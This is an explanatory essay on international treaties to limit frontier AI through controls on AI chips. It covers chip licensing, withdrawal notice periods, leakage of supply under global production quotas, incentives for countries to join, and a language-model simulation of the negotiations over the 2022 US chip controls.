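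Under the Secure Chips Agreement, a state that lost its certification would get no new chips. Its existing chips would keep working but would fall behind newer models within a year or two. To limit the use of chips a country already has, Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest giving each chip a licence for a fixed amount of computing. The chip would stop or slow down when the licence ran out. A country that left an agreement could then lose the use of its data centres as well as its supply of new chips. A firmware version could be ready within about a year, but a well-funded government might get round it. Tamper-resistant hardware would take longer to develop.

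An import ban gives members no direct leverage over a country that makes its own chips. Their main defence is to deny it the tools and parts, which depends on the few suppliers of lithography machines and HBM. The pause button proposal includes a register of such items, from lithography machines to specialised gases, with inspections to detect secret production. The draft by Scher and colleagues goes further and allows only members to have the capacity to make AI chips. That would commit members to opposing an AI chip plant even in a country that had not signed the agreement.

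Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how such agreements might end. Finke reviews earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and finds that none sets conditions for the whole treaty to lapse. They mainly deal with a single state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its aim. For AI, Finke recommends a fixed initial period, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Members could withdraw earlier in extraordinary circumstances.

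The recommended notice period for withdrawal is four months because of leakage. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips for a training run at the agreed limit and starts to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a large AI data centre so far took about four months. With four months' notice, a member could be free of the limit by the time the outsider was ready to train. Four months is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study.

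Four months' notice makes sense for a limit on training, because members would keep their chips and could use them as soon as the notice expired. It may be too long for a quota on production, because a member would also need more chips, and TSMC takes about three months to turn a wafer into a packaged chip. The member could avoid this delay by keeping a reserve, but that would worry other members.

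The law of treaties also sometimes lets a state leave a treaty if circumstances have changed fundamentally. One likely example, according to Finke, is an outsider gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the members. But the provision covers only changes that the parties did not foresee, and drafts already discuss outsiders catching up, so a government would have trouble claiming that nobody had expected it. Writing this ground for leaving into the treaty would be safer.

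If developers expect the limit to expire on a set date, they can spend the last year preparing to expand. Coffee exporters similarly built up stocks under the quotas and sold them when the quotas lapsed.

### Why a global quota rewards outside producers

A ban on sales to China makes AI chips scarce there. Huawei gains Chinese customers, but a buyer in India can still order from Nvidia at the usual price. A quota on world production makes chips scarce in India too, so a producer outside the quota can charge more in every country.

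Suppose the participants supply 96 per cent of the world's AI chips and withdraw a tenth of world output. With a demand elasticity of 0.4 and an outside supply elasticity of 0.2, the leakage formula gives a price rise of about 25 per cent, though this is a rough guide because the formula is meant for smaller changes. Leakage is only 2 per cent at first because outsiders produce so few chips, but the higher price gives every buyer in the world a reason to help them expand.

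A fixed quota also becomes tighter each year in a growing market. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If participants' output would otherwise have grown at that rate, a quota fixed at this year's level would hold it 60 per cent below what it would have been after one year and 84 per cent below after two. If outsiders' output kept growing at the same rate from 4 per cent of the market, their share would be 9 per cent after one year, 21 per cent after two and 39 per cent after three. The last figure is close to the non-participants' share in the earlier commodity example, where half of the reduction leaked.

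Huawei is not on course to grow that fast, because it is short of memory. A global quota would therefore need strict controls on memory and chipmaking tools to keep leakage low, and these controls would matter more as chip prices rose.

A limit on training, by contrast, reduces demand for chips. Companies that could not do large training runs would buy fewer chips for training, which would tend to lower the price and discourage new producers. Economists have made the same point about oil, where a cut in production leaks less if participants also cut their consumption. The size of the effect is uncertain because members would still want chips to run existing models. The pause button combines production quotas with limits on training, so its effect on prices would depend on which was tighter.

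Countries shut out of the market would still face a shortage, whatever happened to the price among members. Their position would be like China's today, with a protected market for any local chipmaker and high profits for smugglers. The strength of these incentives would depend on which countries stayed outside. If China stayed out of a treaty, its existing chip industry could fill part of the gap. If China joined, the remaining outsiders would have almost no advanced production, and most leakage would have to come from smuggling or from secret projects inside member states.

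Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China stopped AI development but did nothing about other countries, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would cause a delay of about six months.

### Reasons to join

The coffee agreement gave importing countries a reason to stay out, because non-members paid less for coffee. The chip drafts reverse this incentive, since a country that stays out gets no advanced chips. Belfield relies on this incentive and presents access to chips as a main reason for governments to accept outside checks on their AI regulation.

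The two cases are more alike for producers. In the example above, participants cut world output by 10 per cent and the price rises by 25 per cent, so spending on chips rises by about an eighth. Most of this would go to the companies with quotas. Taiwan and South Korea might therefore find a production quota profitable, as most coffee exporters did. Buyers would pay for it, and they would have to believe the limit made them safer. Finke assumes that signatories would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

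Dividing the quota would be difficult. Coffee quotas were based on past exports, which pleased Brazil and angered countries whose production was growing. On the same principle, China would get roughly 4 per cent of the world's AI chip production, and it would be very unlikely to sign a treaty that froze its industry at that level. A larger Chinese share would mean a smaller one for the companies that now supply the market. An equal limit on training avoids this dispute but gives up the American lead, which Scher and colleagues list as a drawback of their proposal.

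Importing countries policed the coffee quotas, but China has no duty to police the American export controls. If it signed a treaty, its officials would be responsible for finding unregistered chips in China, including those already smuggled in. They might not search thoroughly, so the draft lets each country check the other for itself.

### A simulation of the chip controls

Nobody can observe how governments would bargain over such a treaty, so some researchers have tried to simulate similar negotiations. *GPS-BENCH* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used language models to play 13 parties affected by the US chip controls of October 2022, including the American and Chinese governments, Nvidia, Chinese chipmakers, TSMC and the European Union. Each party had a profile based on public records of its past actions.

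In the first exercise, the simulated parties argued for ten rounds and almost never changed their positions. In the next, they could propose joint projects and accept or reject each other's proposals. They formed 77 coalitions over six rounds, none of which included both an American and a Chinese party. One group planned secure supply chains for the West, and another planned Chinese self-reliance. Taiwan, the toolmakers' home countries and other parties in the middle joined the Western group.

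Le and colleagues then told each party to include a rival in its proposals. This time, 37 of 72 coalitions included parties from both sides of the US-China divide. The deals included a category of slower chips that both sides would verify, and better market access in return for an end to retaliation. None covered the most advanced chips, which a quota would need to limit.

This is weak evidence about real governments. Changing one instruction changed the result from no cross-border coalitions to about half, and Le and colleagues call the contrast "a property of the instruction". The models were also trained on text written up to about 2024, so their output may have repeated existing accounts of the chip dispute rather than predicted it.

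Other tests in the same study are further reason for caution. In predicting whether a policy would help or harm each party, a single model that assessed all the parties together scored 0.77 out of 1, while separate simulated parties scored 0.65. In another case, the simulation correctly predicted that Nvidia and Microsoft would support an American research programme, but wrongly presented their support as a deal between the two companies. Each had made its own commitment to the government.

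The profiles rely on public records, which seldom show what governments offer one another in private. Real governments have also gone further than the simulated ones would, as Washington and Beijing did in their 2025 deals on mineral exports. But they were trading one restriction for another, which is much easier than agreeing to limit the same technology together.
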